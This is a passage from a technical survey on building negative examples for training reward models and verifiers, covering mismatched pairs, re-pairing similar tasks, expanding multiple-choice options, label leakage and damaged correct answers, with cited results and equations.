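Mismatched pairs have had more success with text. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models using mismatched pairs as the only negative examples. They joined mathematical web pages into one long stream, cut it into passages of 1,536 tokens, and split each passage into a beginning of 512 tokens and a continuation of 1,024. The beginning serves as the task, its true continuation as the right answer, and the other continuations in the batch as wrong answers. They used 11 million tokens, or about 7,200 passages.

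If $s_{ij}$ is the score of beginning $i$ followed by continuation $j$, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j \neq i} -\log \sigma(s_{ii} - s_{ij}) \;+\; c\,L_{\text{center}}$$

$$L_{\text{center}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \Big( s_{ii}^2 + \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}^2 \Big)$$

The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss, which lets all the scores for a task shift up or down together. Noisy labels can also push the differences between scores to extreme values. The second part, called centering, pulls every score gently towards zero, with $c = 0.01$. Centering raised the average gain on RewardBench 2 from 6.4 to 7.7 points, though the maths subset did slightly better without it. It raised the best-of-N gain more, from 2.8 to 5.4 points. Fan and colleagues suggest that centering removes some of the abnormally high scores that best-of-N would otherwise select.

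The next table shows how the other choices affected a model built on Llama-3.2-3B. Each number is the gain in points on RewardBench 2 over the same model before training. The last two rows are for runs that each differ in one way from the run with a batch of 32, which used the web collection FineMath and allowed cuts in the middle of a sentence.

| Setting | Maths | Safety | Other subsets | Average |
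|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 8 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Batch of 16 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.7 | +6.7 |
| Batch of 32 | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +7.7 |
| Cuts only between sentences | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| InfiWebMath instead of FineMath | +14.2 | +4.4 | +5.1 | +5.3 |

Larger batches produce more comparisons from the same text. The 7,200 passages give about 50,000 wrong pairs in batches of 8 and about 220,000 in batches of 32. A larger batch is also more likely to contain a hard case. If 1% of continuations are close enough in topic to be confusing, a passage is paired with at least one of them 7% of the time in a batch of 8 and 27% of the time in a batch of 32.

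Splitting mid-sentence has the most striking effect in the table. Fan and colleagues attribute this to harder negatives. When they split only at sentence boundaries, their procedure discards many stretches of text, so the passages left in a batch come from unrelated pages. Without that restriction, many passages in a batch are neighbours from the same page, and the scorer has to detect finer mismatches. This explanation is plausible, but splitting mid-sentence also adds an easy clue, because the true continuation has to finish the sentence grammatically. An experiment that held the source pages fixed and moved only the cut would separate the two effects.

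These gains are probably somewhat too high because they are peaks during training, chosen using the benchmark itself, and the subsets can peak at different times. The starting score also varies. Five versions of the untrained model that differed only in their random last layer averaged about 26 on RewardBench 2, with a 95% confidence interval from 22 to 30. In absolute terms, the 3-billion-parameter Llama-based model ended at 36.2, while Skywork-Reward-V2, a model of the same size trained on human-curated preferences, scores 74.7. The best web-trained model, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached 57.0, in the middle of the range for supervised 7-billion-parameter models.

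In best-of-N tests, Fan and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers from Llama models of three sizes on two maths benchmarks, a test of recognising hateful statements and a test of instruction following. The 3-billion-parameter scorer barely improved the smallest policy's results. Gains were clearer for larger policies and for the Qwen-based scorer, which beat at least one of two Skywork models in several cases. Skywork was still stronger in most settings, but it was trained on 26 million preference pairs, so the web-trained model comes surprisingly close for the resources used to train it.

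### How much the pretrained model already knew

Fan and colleagues also used the Qwen-based scorer as the reward in reinforcement learning. As a control, they used the same Qwen model with a random last layer and no reward training. The table gives test accuracy in percent, after the best of five passes through the training data.

| Reward | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
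|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained scorer | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Scorer trained on web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork, 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork, 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

On MATH with the smaller policy, the web-trained scorer produced a gain of 15.2 points and the untrained one produced a gain of 13.1. Fan and colleagues conclude that the learned reward drives the improvement because the trained scorer wins in every column, but its margin is only 0.7 to 2.1 points. The rest of the gain can't have come from mismatched pairs, since the untrained scorer produced it without them. It is not clear why a random last layer helps so much. It computes an arbitrary function of a strong model's representation of the answer, and that function may happen to favour solutions that are tidy or that finish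 within the 512-token limit.

The benchmark results show a larger effect of training. Since 7,200 passages are far too few to teach a model mathematics, the training probably teaches the last layer to use what the model already represents, including whether a continuation follows from what came before. For a model that can follow an argument, the ratio $p(y \mid x)/p(y)$ captures more than the topic. If a problem gives a room 24 feet by 48 and a continuation works with other dimensions, the continuation doesn't fit, even though both are about rooms. Some mismatches of this kind are also errors. Human preferences seem to contain the same signal. When Fan and colleagues ran a Skywork model on some of their passages, it scored the true continuations about 4 points above the mismatched ones, roughly the margin that their own model learned.

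This may also explain why mismatched captions failed for Li and colleagues. Captions of unrelated images describe different subjects, so a coarse check is enough to detect a mismatch, whereas passages from the same maths page share their subject and notation. The two teams probably also used different baselines. The untrained models in Li and colleagues' main results score an answer by the probability they assign to it, and this baseline is harder to beat than a model with a random last layer.

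### Borrowing from similar tasks

Similar-task re-pairing is designed to produce such close comparisons. In the Australian example, if the negatives come from other questions about Australian cities, the score of "Sydney" drops from 0.98 to 0.05, because "Sydney" is now a typical wrong answer. But the sentence on cells never appears in training, so its score is undefined and the team also needs some random re-pairings. The share of negatives that say "Canberra", and are therefore right, also rises from 0.01% to 2%.

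In 2024, reward models were bad at such comparisons. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built a test called Contrast Instructions from pairs of similar tasks with different answers. One pair asks what RAM stands for in computing and what ROM stands for. They kept only pairs with a cosine between 0.75 and 0.9, so that the tasks were close but not equivalent. Reward models built on LLaMa-7B and trained on ordinary preference pairs had to match tasks and answers in both directions:

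| | Choose the answer for a given task | Choose the task for a given answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The same reward models scored 75.6% on the usual test of ranking two answers to one task. Both answers in an ordinary preference pair address the task, so training did little to teach the models to detect an answer that belongs to a different task.

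Three of the paper's authors judged 100 examples, and their majority vote disagreed with the intended matching almost a fifth of the time. Some swapped answers are acceptable. In one pair from a paraphrasing dataset, both tasks are tweets about EJ Manuel being the first quarterback picked in a draft, and either paraphrase would work for either tweet. The upper limit of 0.9 on cosine similarity did not exclude this pair, so a team that wants to train on such pairs should read a sample of its own swaps before choosing a limit.

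Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned a reward model on pairs of this kind from Stack Exchange and used it to train a chat model. Raters preferred the new model's answers in 42.2% of 500 comparisons and the old model's in 31.1%. On a scale from 0 to 100%, usefulness rose from 50.9% to 57.8%. Factuality barely changed, from 49.1% to 50.0%, as one would expect if re-pairing teaches a reward model to judge whether an answer fits the question more than whether it is true. More surprisingly, relevance didn't improve either, but it was already at 92% and had little room to rise.

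More recent reward models handle mismatches much better. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, scored each answer in a set of chat data under its own prompt and under four random other prompts. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored the answer highest under its own prompt 99% of the time and Tulu-3-8B-RM 88% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They also had a language model write three related prompts that asked for something else. A related prompt usually lowered an answer's score less than a random one did. For the Skywork model, the drop was 2.2 standard deviations instead of 3.2. Two of the models they tested still scored the answer higher under its own prompt than under all three related ones at least 94% of the time.

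These figures aren't directly comparable with the 49.4% from 2024, because the prompts differ and were chosen differently. They suggest that a team starting from a good released reward model would gain little from training on random mismatches, since the model can already detect them. A team that starts from a plain language model and trains on right/wrong labels probably has more to gain. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same preference data, a random wrong prompt lowered the score by about 2.8 standard deviations when the training targets were graded ratings, but only 1.95 when they were 1 or 0.

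Maths may be a special case. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that deleting the question from a reward model's input generally changed the scores less than deleting the solution steps and keeping only the final answer. This may be partly because a worked solution repeats most of the question's numbers, so the question can be guessed from it. But a scorer that checks only whether a solution is coherent will also approve a correct solution to a different problem. Swapping solutions between problems with the same structure but different numbers would target this weakness.

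### Borrowing from later in the same solution

The closest available mismatch comes from within a single worked solution. Agrawal and colleagues use it in PRISM, their method for training verifiers that judge individual steps, after rejecting random steps from other problems as often too easy. PRISM takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as a wrong continuation at an earlier point. Suppose someone solving $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$ has just written that they will factor the left side. The correct next step is $(x-2)(x-3) = 0$, and the negative is the later step "so $x = 2$ or $x = 3$".

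That later step is true. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that such a step may be correct, but they label it wrong because it comes too early. The label is a false negative if the verifier should estimate the probability that a step is mathematically valid. It is defensible if the verifier should judge whether a step is justified by what has been written so far, although a capable solver might reasonably skip the factoring.

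Human labels in the PRM800K dataset gave about 26,000 pairs of a right and a wrong step, and using later steps as wrong steps raised the total to about 220,000. Training then goes from easy pairs to hard ones and leaves out any pair in which the existing verifier scores the wrong step higher. This rule may remove some of the false negatives, since a verifier is likely to score a valid later step highly. But it also removes the verifier's worst mistakes, which most need correcting.

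The following results are for Qwen-PRM-7B on PRMBench, a benchmark of individual reasoning steps.

| Training | Wrong steps approved | Right steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original verifier | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Pairwise loss, without later steps | 60.6% | 7.2% |
| Pointwise loss, with later steps | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pairwise loss, with later steps (PRISM) | 47.1% | 12.7% |

Adding later steps to the pairwise training reduced approval of wrong steps by a further 13.5 percentage points but increased rejection of right steps by 5.5 points. Both changes would be expected if some of the new negatives were valid steps, but they would also appear in any verifier that became stricter overall. Agrawal and colleagues consider the tradeoff worthwhile because drawing more samples in best-of-N makes up for rejected right answers but not for approved wrong ones.

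The benefit is less clear on other tests. ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can find the first mistake in a solution, and it reports separate accuracies for solutions with and without a mistake. On MATH500 problems, PRISM raised one of these accuracies from 67.0% to 72.6% but lowered the other from 91.1% to 82.0%, so the combined score stayed at about 77. On olympiad problems, the combined score fell from 66.7 to 64.8. When PRISM was used as the reward for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K but fell from 5.0% to 4.0% on olympiad problems.

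A pairwise loss requires only that the proper next step score higher than the later one, which is reasonable even when both are true. Cross-entropy would push the later step's score towards zero, and with it the scores of similar true statements. A team that uses later steps as negatives should therefore train on them with a pairwise loss and keep them out of any set in which a label of 0 means "incorrect".

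## Using every wrong option in classification and multiple-choice tasks

When a task comes with a list of possible answers, a team can use every option except the recorded one as a wrong answer, instead of borrowing wrong answers from other tasks. For a message about a late parcel with the recorded label "delivery", the team keeps that pair as an example labelled right and adds three labelled wrong, pairing the message with "billing", "returns" and "technical fault". An item with $K$ options yields one right example and $K-1$ wrong ones. If exactly one option is right, this avoids the accidental matches that shuffling produces.

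A team can expand multiple-choice exams in the same way. Exam writers call the wrong options distractors and choose them to be plausible. *Distractor Generation in Multiple-Choice Tasks* (Alhazmi, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a question about which part of the eye lets light in. The answer is the pupil, and the distractors are the iris, the retina and the eyelid. An instruction-tuning set may record only "pupil" as the answer, but if the prompt lists the options, a script can recover the other three. If a classification set's prompts don't list the labels, the team can collect them from the recorded answers.

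The 4,000 classification tasks in the running example become 4,000 right and 12,000 wrong examples, so the base rate of right examples is 25%. A scorer that always answers "wrong" is 75% accurate, and one that gives every pair a score of 0.25 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.562. A trained verifier's results are meaningful only if its accuracy is higher and its loss is lower than these baselines.

Expansion also gives the score a simple meaning. Every option of every task appears exactly once, so the best possible score for a pair is the probability that the option is right for that task:

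$$s^* = p(y \mid x)$$

For a message that is 60% likely to be ordinary and 40% likely to be spam, the two labels get scores of 0.60 and 0.40, whereas random re-pairing ranked spam above ordinary.

### Tasks with many options

The number of wrong examples grows with the number of options. BANKING77, a dataset introduced in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020), sorts 13,083 customer queries to a bank into 77 intents. Pairing every query with every intent gives 13,083 right examples and 994,308 wrong ones. Only 1.3% of the examples are right, so a scorer that always answers "wrong" is 98.7% accurate.

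Such tasks can also make up most of a mixed training set. If the 4,000 classification tasks in the running example had 77 options each, and the team made one negative for each of the 6,000 open-ended tasks, the open-ended examples would be less than 4% of the training set.

**Sampling** keeps only a few wrong options per task, for example three of the 76. This takes little compute and brings the base rate of correct answers back to 25%. But a random draw of three includes the most confusing option only 4% of the time. Drawing new options on each pass through the data helps, but after ten passes the scorer has still been trained on that option for only a third of the tasks.

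**Reweighting** keeps all the options and shrinks the loss on the wrong ones. *VERA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained a verifier for commonsense statements this way. It divided each example's loss by the number of examples from the same item with the same label, so the right option counts as much as all the wrong ones together. The verifier still has to process every option, which may be why *VERA* also capped each item at four options.

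**A softmax loss** compares the options of one item with each other. If $z_c$ is the score of option $c$ before $\sigma$ turns it into a probability, and option 1 is right, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_1}}{\sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{z_c}}$$

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. There is one loss per item, however many options it has, so the imbalance disappears.

The table compares the methods on a task with 77 options. The last column gives the ideal score for an option with a 10% chance of being right.

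| Method | Wrong options processed | Weight on the right option | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full expansion | 76 | 1.3% | 0.10 |
| Three sampled options | 3 | 25% | 0.74 |
| Reweighting | 76 | 50% | 0.89 |
| Softmax | 76 | one loss per item | not fixed |

Sampling and reweighting raise the scores, so a threshold of 0.5 accepts options that are probably wrong. With reweighting, any option with a probability above $1/K$ passes. The team can restore the probabilities by subtracting $\log(76/3) = 3.2$ from $z$ after sampling or $\log 76 = 4.3$ after reweighting. No such correction exists for softmax because it, like Bradley-Terry, depends only on the differences between scores.

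### Separate labels or a softmax

Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues (2022), in *Two is Better than Many?*, trained the same language models with a separate right/wrong label for each option and with a softmax across the options. Each model then picked the option it scored highest. Separate labels did better on most of their datasets. The softmax did better on Physical IQA, by 87.8% to 86.1% with the larger DeBERTa model, and on another dataset whose right and wrong options share most of their words. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that comparing the options directly helps when they differ only slightly.

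The model with separate labels was much better at ranking the options than at judging each one right or wrong. On QASC, a set of science questions with eight options, it ranked the right option highest for 75% of the questions. It classified all eight options correctly for only 43%, and for 37% it called every option wrong. A team that wants to use a threshold should therefore measure the accuracy of the separate verdicts, because accuracy at picking an option can be high even when those verdicts are often wrong.

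A softmax has its own weakness, because training only requires the scorer to rank the right option above the particular alternatives it is given. In *What do we expect from Multiple-choice QA Systems?*, Shah, Gupta and Roth (2020) replaced one wrong option with a copy of the question, and that option's supporting text with ten copies of the question. On QASC, the accuracy of a softmax-trained model fell from 85.2% to 7.9%. They then switched to separate labels for each option and added negatives in which the question, the option or the supporting text was blank or came from elsewhere. Accuracy under the same attack rose to 38.0%, but accuracy on the normal test fell by 2.6 points. With the question removed, the softmax-trained model scored 34.3% and the new model 12.3%, which is about chance for eight options, as desired. These runs combined both changes, so they don't show how much the separate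 labels contributed.

A team can also train with a softmax and choose a threshold afterwards. *LLM Distillation for Efficient Few-Shot Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2024) did this with questions and options written by a language model, using the average score across all options as the threshold. The resulting model had a higher F1 than one trained on separate labels from generated data. A team could reasonably use both losses, as Liu and colleagues did. In their tests, removing the softmax mainly hurt multiple-choice results, while removing the separate labels substantially hurt results on true/false questions.

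### Labels that are right more often than others

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 product reviews are positive. Expansion produces 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong examples, but "positive" is right 900 times and wrong 100 times, and the reverse is true for "negative". A scorer that reads only the label is therefore 90% accurate, and its loss can fall from 0.693 to 0.325.

This scorer also rejects 900 of the 1,000 wrong examples, but all 900 are positive reviews labelled "negative". The 90% rejection rate overstates how well the scorer detects errors if the policy's typical mistake is to call a negative review "positive", because the scorer approves every such mistake.

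Random re-pairing doesn't have this problem. A team that expands options can also avoid it by weighting each task by the inverse of its label's frequency. Here each positive review would get 1/9 the weight of a negative one, so "positive" would be right and wrong equally often in the weighted data. The scores would then be based on half of all reviews being positive. A review that is really 60% likely to be positive would get a score of 0.14, so a team that needs true probabilities has to correct the scores for the weighting.

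The leak is smaller when there are more labels and their shares differ less. If the four labels in the running example have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a model that reads only the label cuts the loss from 0.562 to 0.527.

Multiple-choice questions can leak the right answer in the same way, even though each question has its own options. Chao, Hu and Sha (2017), in *Being Negative but Constructively*, studied Visual7W, a set of questions about images with four options each. People had written the wrong options, and answers that were right for some question appeared as wrong options 7.2 times on average, compared with the 10.7 expected by chance. They trained a small network to score each answer separately without the image or the question, and it picked the right option 52.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A rule that only counted how often each answer had been right or wrong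 in the training set reached 48.7%.

To fix this, they built the wrong options from correct answers to similar questions and to other questions about the same image. They call the principle neutrality, meaning that a wrong option should be as likely as the right one to serve as a correct answer. Reusing answers brings back the risk that a supposedly wrong option is also correct, so they discarded candidates whose wording or meaning was too close to the right answer.

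### When more than one option is right

Expansion avoids accidental matches only if the options exclude each other, and in real datasets they often overlap. Tobacco3482 sorts document images into ten categories. *Label Errors in the Tobacco3482 Dataset* (2024) found that 583 of the images, or 16.7%, fit more than one category. Expanding the dataset would create at least 583 false negatives among about 31,000 negative examples.

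The error rate is only 1.9%, compared with 10% for shuffling ten balanced labels. But the errors are concentrated in a few pairs of categories, because most of the ambiguous documents are both reports and memos. If half of these documents are labeled "report" and half "memo", the best-fitting score for each label is 0.5, even though both are correct.

The 77 banking intents contain a similar case. *High-quality Conversational Systems* (2022) describes a query labeled "topup_transfer_charge" for which a classifier predicted "transfer_fee_charged". The difference between the two intents is unclear, and the paper suggests merging them or dividing them differently. A team that only needs training data could leave the overlapping label out of the negatives. It shouldn't do this for every pair that a classifier confuses, because some of those confusions are hard but genuine mistakes, which the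 verifier most needs in its training data.

Adding options raises the risk that a question has a "wrong" option that is actually right. MMLU is a collection of exam questions with four options, and its successor MMLU-Pro has up to ten, many of them written by GPT-4 Turbo. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, used language models to check both for writing flaws, and found such an option in 10% of MMLU questions and 22% of MMLU-Pro questions. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes, and the recorded answer is "zero", but "does not change" is among the wrong options. The error rate per option may not have risen. If errors are independent across options, the rate is about 3.5% per option in MMLU, with three wrong options per question, and about 2.7% in MMLU-Pro, with nine.

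Some questions can't be expanded because an option only makes sense next to the others, such as "None of the above" or any option in a question that asks which of the following is best. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate whether MMLU-Pro questions were answerable without their options. With a strict threshold, about 5,500 of 12,000 passed. A team can drop the rest or keep the full list of options in the task text, though the scorer can then use clues from comparing them.

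### Vera, a verifier for commonsense statements

Liu and colleagues applied this method on a large scale in 2023. Their model, Vera, estimates the probability that a single statement is true. They trained it on about 7 million statements derived from 19 question-answering datasets and two knowledge bases.

For multiple-choice questions, a conversion model combined the question with each option to form a statement. For example, "What eye part allows light to enter?" with the option "iris" would become "The iris allows light to enter the eye." Each yes/no question became a statement and kept its recorded label. This part of the data contained about 400,000 statements.

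Liu and colleagues also added wrong answers written by a language model, so that Vera would not depend too much on how people write distractors. A small model sampled 50 answers to a question, and they kept the three least probable, provided that each had a probability below 0.15. They chose this limit because, in the examples they read, answers above it were more likely to be plausible. The filter reduces false negatives, but it discards many near misses. It also isn't a reliable test of correctness, because a correct answer with unusual wording can be improbable.

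Most of the data came from the knowledge bases, which hold only true statements. Liu and colleagues therefore made three false statements from each true one by replacing its subject with random subjects from the same knowledge base. "Bees make honey" might become "Bicycles make honey". This is random re-pairing within a sentence, and it has the same weaknesses. Most of the new statements are easy to recognize as false, but a few are true, as when "Bees have wings" becomes "Wasps have wings". For these reasons, Liu and colleagues trained Vera on these statements first and on the question-answering data afterwards.

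The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{bin}} + L_{\text{mc}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{ctr}}$$

where $L_{\text{bin}}$ is the reweighted cross-entropy and $L_{\text{mc}}$ is the softmax over statements from the same item. The third term is a contrastive loss, which acts on the model's internal representations $h$ and not on its scores. For statement $i$, let $P$ be the other statements in the batch with the same label and $N$ those with the opposite label. Then

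$$L_{\text{ctr}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{j \in P} e^{\cos(h_i, h_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{j \in P \cup N} e^{\cos(h_i, h_j)/\tau}}$$

with $\tau = 0.05$. The loss is small when true statements lie close to other true statements and far from false ones, whatever they are about.

Vera's average accuracy was 85.5% on benchmarks whose training data it had seen, 81.7% on unseen benchmarks with similar tasks and 83.4% on unseen benchmarks with less similar tasks. Flan-T5, the strongest of the existing models they compared, scored 79.5%, 77.6% and 78.9%. Splitting the results by format gives a less even picture:

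| Benchmarks | Vera | Flan-T5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, seen | 86.6 | 80.6 | 71.8 |
| Multiple choice, unseen, similar | 78.7 | 73.2 | 71.8 |
| Multiple choice, unseen, less similar | 86.7 | 80.5 | 66.2 |
| True/false, seen | 68.6 | 62.3 | 81.0 |
| True/false, unseen, similar | 93.4 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| True/false, unseen, less similar | 75.1 | 74.8 | 80.5 |

On unseen benchmarks, Vera's lead over Flan-T5 comes almost entirely from multiple-choice tasks. On true/false tasks, where it judges a single statement, Vera scored about the same as Flan-T5 and below GPT-4. GPT-4's multiple-choice scores are probably too low, because it returned only "yes" or "no" and Liu and colleagues had to break ties at random. Its true/false scores don't have that problem, but the table includes only four true/false benchmarks.

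Removing the contrastive loss or the model-written answers mainly hurt results on unseen benchmarks. Adding the model-written answers slightly lowered accuracy on seen benchmarks, which fits the idea that, without them, Vera relied on patterns in the distractors people wrote for those benchmarks.

Judging options separately was still harder for models than choosing among them in 2025. The general reason, according to Chandak and colleagues, is that a perfect verifier can solve any multiple-choice question by checking each option, while a model that can only choose relies on one of the options being right. When they tested Qwen2.5-7B on hard maths problems, it judged every option correctly on about 50% of them, close to its accuracy when writing its own answer. It did significantly better when it could see all the options and pick one.

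### Picking the right option without the question

Chandak and colleagues also measured how much the options reveal about the correct answer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They trained it on each benchmark's training set, or on half of the test set if there was no training set, and tested it on options from questions not used in training.

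| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

Some of the clues are easy to spot. In one MMLU-Pro question about entropy, nine options end in the unit "J/K" and the right one is "0". In another, the right option is much longer than the others. The fine-tuned model did even better on GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of HellaSwag that was meant to be free of such clues.

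Wrong options written by language models seem to make it easier to pick the correct answer without seeing the question. Options-only accuracy is 14 points above guessing on MMLU and 31 points above it on MMLU-Pro. It reached 61% on YourBench's imitation of MMLU, where a language model wrote both the questions and the options. These comparisons also change the number of options or the questions, so they don't isolate the effect of who wrote the wrong options, but the results are all consistent with it.

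Models can pick the right option without seeing the question and without relying on superficial clues. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) read the reasoning of language models that were given only the options. Some used superficial clues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Others ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. On ARC, a set of school science questions, when a model tried to guess the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it picked the right option and 9% of the time if it picked a wrong one.

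*BenchMarker* used this to criticize options-only accuracy as a measure of shortcuts. Three language models answered without seeing the question, then guessed what it was. On TruthfulQA they picked the right option for 83% of the questions (the match with Chandak and colleagues' figure is a coincidence, since the models and method differed). Balepur and colleagues then set aside the cases where the models had guessed the question correctly, which left 6% as evidence of shortcuts.

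This reply probably goes too far for TruthfulQA. The same audit found 47% of its questions online, so the models may have recognised the options and remembered the question. The models also guessed the question after choosing an answer, so a correct guess doesn't prove that they used the question to choose. Chandak and colleagues got similar results on TruthfulQA v2, MMLU and HellaSwag with DeBERTa, a much smaller and older model that is less likely to reconstruct a missing question. Options-only accuracy overstates the problem for strong models that reason, but superficial clues clearly exist, and models learn to use them during fine-tuning.

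Chandak and colleagues' model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro before fine-tuning and 41% after it. Training a verifier on expanded options is also fine-tuning, and it rewards the use of any clue that predicts the label. Clues that inflate a benchmark score can therefore become part of what the verifier checks if they appear in its training set.

Some of these clues disappear when a verifier reads one option at a time. It can't detect that the other nine options end in "J/K" or infer the question from the list. But it can still learn that long answers tend to be right or that certain phrases appear only in distractors. The network that Chao and colleagues trained on single answers shows that such clues can be strong. In classification tasks with a fixed set of labels, the list is always the same, so the only clue it provides is how common each label is.

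A clue about authorship would do the most damage. If people wrote the right options and a language model wrote the wrong ones, a verifier may learn that machine-written text is wrong. That rule works well on held-out data from the same dataset. In use, however, every answer comes from a language model, so the verifier may reject all of them or prefer whichever sounds least like a machine. Having the model that wrote the wrong options also rewrite the right ones would remove some of the difference.

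### How much a few hundred wrong options can teach

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found that a small number of wrong options can have a large effect. They made two fine-tuned copies of the language model Mistral-7B. One learned to write the right answers to ARC questions, and the other learned to write wrong ones. To score an option, they took its log-likelihood under the first copy and subtracted its log-likelihood under the second:

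$$\text{score}(x,y) = \log p_{\text{right}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{wrong}}(y \mid x)$$

The original model answered 60% of the ARC test questions correctly. Fine-tuning on 6,615 right answers raised this to 66%, and subtracting a copy trained on an equal number of wrong answers raised it to 81%. Most of the gain came early, with nearly 15 points added by going from 64 to 128 wrong answers. Doubling the number of right answers added less than one point. Results were similar when the original model replaced the copy trained on right answers.

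Hamdan and Yuret use the unedited wrong options of the same question as negatives, which they call near misses. For "Which substance is a compound?", where the answer is "table salt", the near miss is "salt water". They compared near misses with wrong options from other ARC questions, such as "reduce the energy requirements", and with unrelated text from HellaSwag, such as "is playing the piano". Near misses worked best, but even the HellaSwag text brought accuracy to 70%.

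Unrelated text helps, possibly because subtracting the second copy's score corrects for how common or fluent an option is in general. When the second copy learns from answers to other questions, the resulting score is close to the log ratio $p(y \mid x)/p(y)$ that a model learns from random re-pairing. Wrong options from the same question instead teach the second copy which mistakes are tempting for that question, which is much closer to what a verifier needs.

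Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge needed to answer, and that it learned from the negatives to separate correct answers from plausible mistakes. That may be right, since a few hundred wrong answers can't contain much science. But the same writers produced the training and test options, so the second copy could also have learned how distractors are worded. Hamdan and Yuret's method raised accuracy on HellaSwag from 83% to 96%, and Chandak and colleagues' model reached 87% on it when given only the endings. Training the second copy on wrong options without their questions would show how much of the gain comes from wording.

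The method gives a score for ranking options, and Hamdan and Yuret tested it only on multiple-choice questions. Their results support including the wrong options of the same item, even if there are only a few hundred, but don't show how a verifier trained on them would judge answers that a model wrote freely.

### From short options to free text

A policy may answer the question about the late parcel with a full sentence, such as "This is a delivery problem, because the parcel should have arrived on Monday." A verifier that has seen only single labels has not been trained to find the answer in such a sentence or check the reason given for it.

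Vera offers some evidence that training on answer options can transfer to sentences written by a model. Liu and colleagues collected 27 commonsense errors made by ChatGPT from the internet and wrote a corrected version of each. Vera caught 20 of the errors and wrongly flagged about two of the corrected statements. The sample is small and contains only single sentences. Liu and colleagues also warn that Vera is not very robust to paraphrases and negations and that they did not train it for long inputs.

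Writing the labels into sentences, as Vera's conversion does, narrows the gap. The team should vary the sentence patterns so that the verifier doesn't depend on one form. It should also use the same patterns for right and wrong labels, or the verifier could learn to tell them apart by the pattern alone.

Using every wrong option creates another shortcut when the training set also contains longer answers. In the running example, the classification tasks give 16,000 short examples, of which 25% are correct. If each open-ended task has one negative, there are also 12,000 long examples, of which 50% are correct. A verifier can then reduce its loss by scoring short answers lower than long ones. Keeping only one randomly chosen wrong option per classification task removes this difference by making half of the short examples correct too. The 6,000 open-ended tasks still need negatives from another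 source, because a task like declining a dinner invitation has no ready list of wrong answers.

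## Damaging a correct answer to make a wrong one

For open-ended tasks, a team can make a wrong answer by damaging the right one it has. Changing "Friday" to "Thursday" in the dinner email gives a near miss with the same length, the same tone and almost the same words, which a scorer can't reject by topic alone. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a kind of error, such as a wrong day.
2. Apply it to a correct answer.
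3. Check that the result is wrong.
4. Record where the edit is, as a finer label than "wrong".

The kind of damage matters a lot, as the kennel problem shows. The task is to find how much food three Shepherds, which eat 5 kg each a day, and two Bulldogs, which eat 3 kg each a day, need for a week. A correct solution has four steps: the Shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kg a day, the Bulldogs eat 2 × 3 = 6 kg a day, together they eat 15 + 6 = 21 kg a day, and in a week they eat 21 × 7 = 147 kg.

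| Damage | Result | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled words | "eat 15 day The × kg 5 a Shepherds = 3 ..." | none |
| Repetition | The first step, over and over | none |
| Copied input | The question again | none |
| Changed number | "2 × 3 = 8", other steps untouched | 147 |
| Swapped names | "The Bulldogs eat 3 × 5 = 15 kg, the Shepherds eat 2 × 3 = 6 kg" | 147 |
| Changed operator, later steps recomputed | "3 + 5 = 8", "8 + 6 = 14", "14 × 7 = 98" | 98 |
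| Dropped constraint | "Together they eat 21 kg, so the kennel needs 21 kg" | 21 |
| Rewriting by a language model | "Five dogs eat 4 kg each on average, so 5 × 4 × 7 = 140" | 140 |

Two of the edits leave the final answer correct. The solutions they produce are valid negatives for a verifier that judges steps, but are mislabeled as negatives for one that judges only the final answer.

### Crude damage

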